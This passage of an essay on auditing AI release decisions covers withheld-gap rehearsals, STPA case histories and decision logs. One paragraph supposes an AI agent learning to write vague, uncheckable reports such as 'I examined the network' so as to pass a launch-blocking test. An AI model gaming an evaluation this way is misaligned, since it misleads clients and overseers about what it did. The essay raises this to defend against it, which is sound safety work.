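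No published study seems to have run this test on a release decision. The hidden-profile experiments are similar, because their groups often failed to bring out facts that one member knew. Dominguez and colleagues describe a precedent for the rehearsal, the American military's Hallmark programme. Every few months, real space operators spent a week on a simulated operations floor while researchers assessed how well new software supported their decisions. Such events can take months to plan, but a release meeting needs only a room, some documents and a few hours.

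Finding enough teams would be harder. Suppose six of ten teams with the list notice the gap, compared with two of ten without it. Even if the list had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six. Few companies could assemble twenty teams of senior people, so they would have to combine results over several years or use less senior staff. People who know about the test will also look harder than usual, so the company could hide the omission in an ordinary rehearsal, provided someone reveals it before anyone makes a real decision.

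### Do the findings change decisions?

The missile defence analysis passed this test. Engineers had already used standard methods on the system when the two analysts looked for ways it might launch a missile by accident. According to the *STPA Primer*, they found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months.

Leveson also describes a failure of this kind, in which analysts identified the right information but it made no difference. A similar analysis of the positioning system on US Navy escort vessels found dangers that the usual methods had missed. An admiral rejected it because the Navy's own method had worked for 40 years. Within two months of the system entering service, an escort vessel collided with a submarine in a way the analysts had described.

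An AI company could ask its decision-makers to write down what they plan to do, once just before reading each important finding and once afterwards. This would take five minutes and would stop people from claiming later that they had always intended to delay. A single finding that changes nothing is not a concern, but if a year's findings have not changed any release, safeguard or date, the company is probably asking the wrong questions or ignoring the answers.

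Counting changed decisions is a crude measure, because it includes decisions changed by false alarms. The company would also have to check later whether the changes looked sensible, which is hard when it held a model back and never learned what would have happened after a release.

### Problems the list could cause

Cummings and colleagues' 50 requirements were for one person repairing power supplies. A chief executive given 50 specifications would be no better off than the managers Ackoff described. The analyst should send most of the needs to the people who can act on them, and give the chief executive only the few that could change her choice, perhaps five. She should also be able to see which needs the analyst left off her list and why.

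Both the analysis and the testing take time, but the company can do much of the analysis before the model exists, because the options, the roles and most of the hierarchy do not depend on test results. Some needs will still turn up in the last week before release. If there is no time to test for one of them, the company can choose an option that depends less on the missing information, such as releasing the agent to five firms and having people check its reports.

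Once the training team knows that a test can block a launch, it will want the agent to pass. Training the agent to write true reports would be welcome, but the agent might learn to write vague ones instead. A statement like "I examined the network" is hard to prove false and gives the client almost no information. Testers should count a report as a failure if it is too vague to check. The company can share the question with the training team while keeping the tasks secret, and write new tasks for each release.

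False confidence is harder to prevent. Even Leveson, who wants to give analysts more help, worries in the *STPA Primer* that a checklist of common causes would limit what they consider. The hospital teams' lists contained 83 different failures between them and must have looked thorough, but a reader could not have told from them that missed doses had been left out. Asking colleagues to look for gaps helps only if they reply. Shebl and colleagues wrote to 56 hospital staff and heard back from three, one of whom pointed out that the teams had forgotten to include checking patients for allergies.

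The company could state on the first page how many withheld incidents its earlier lists missed. A chief executive who reads that the last list missed four out of ten is less likely to take a full set of answers as proof that the agent is safe.
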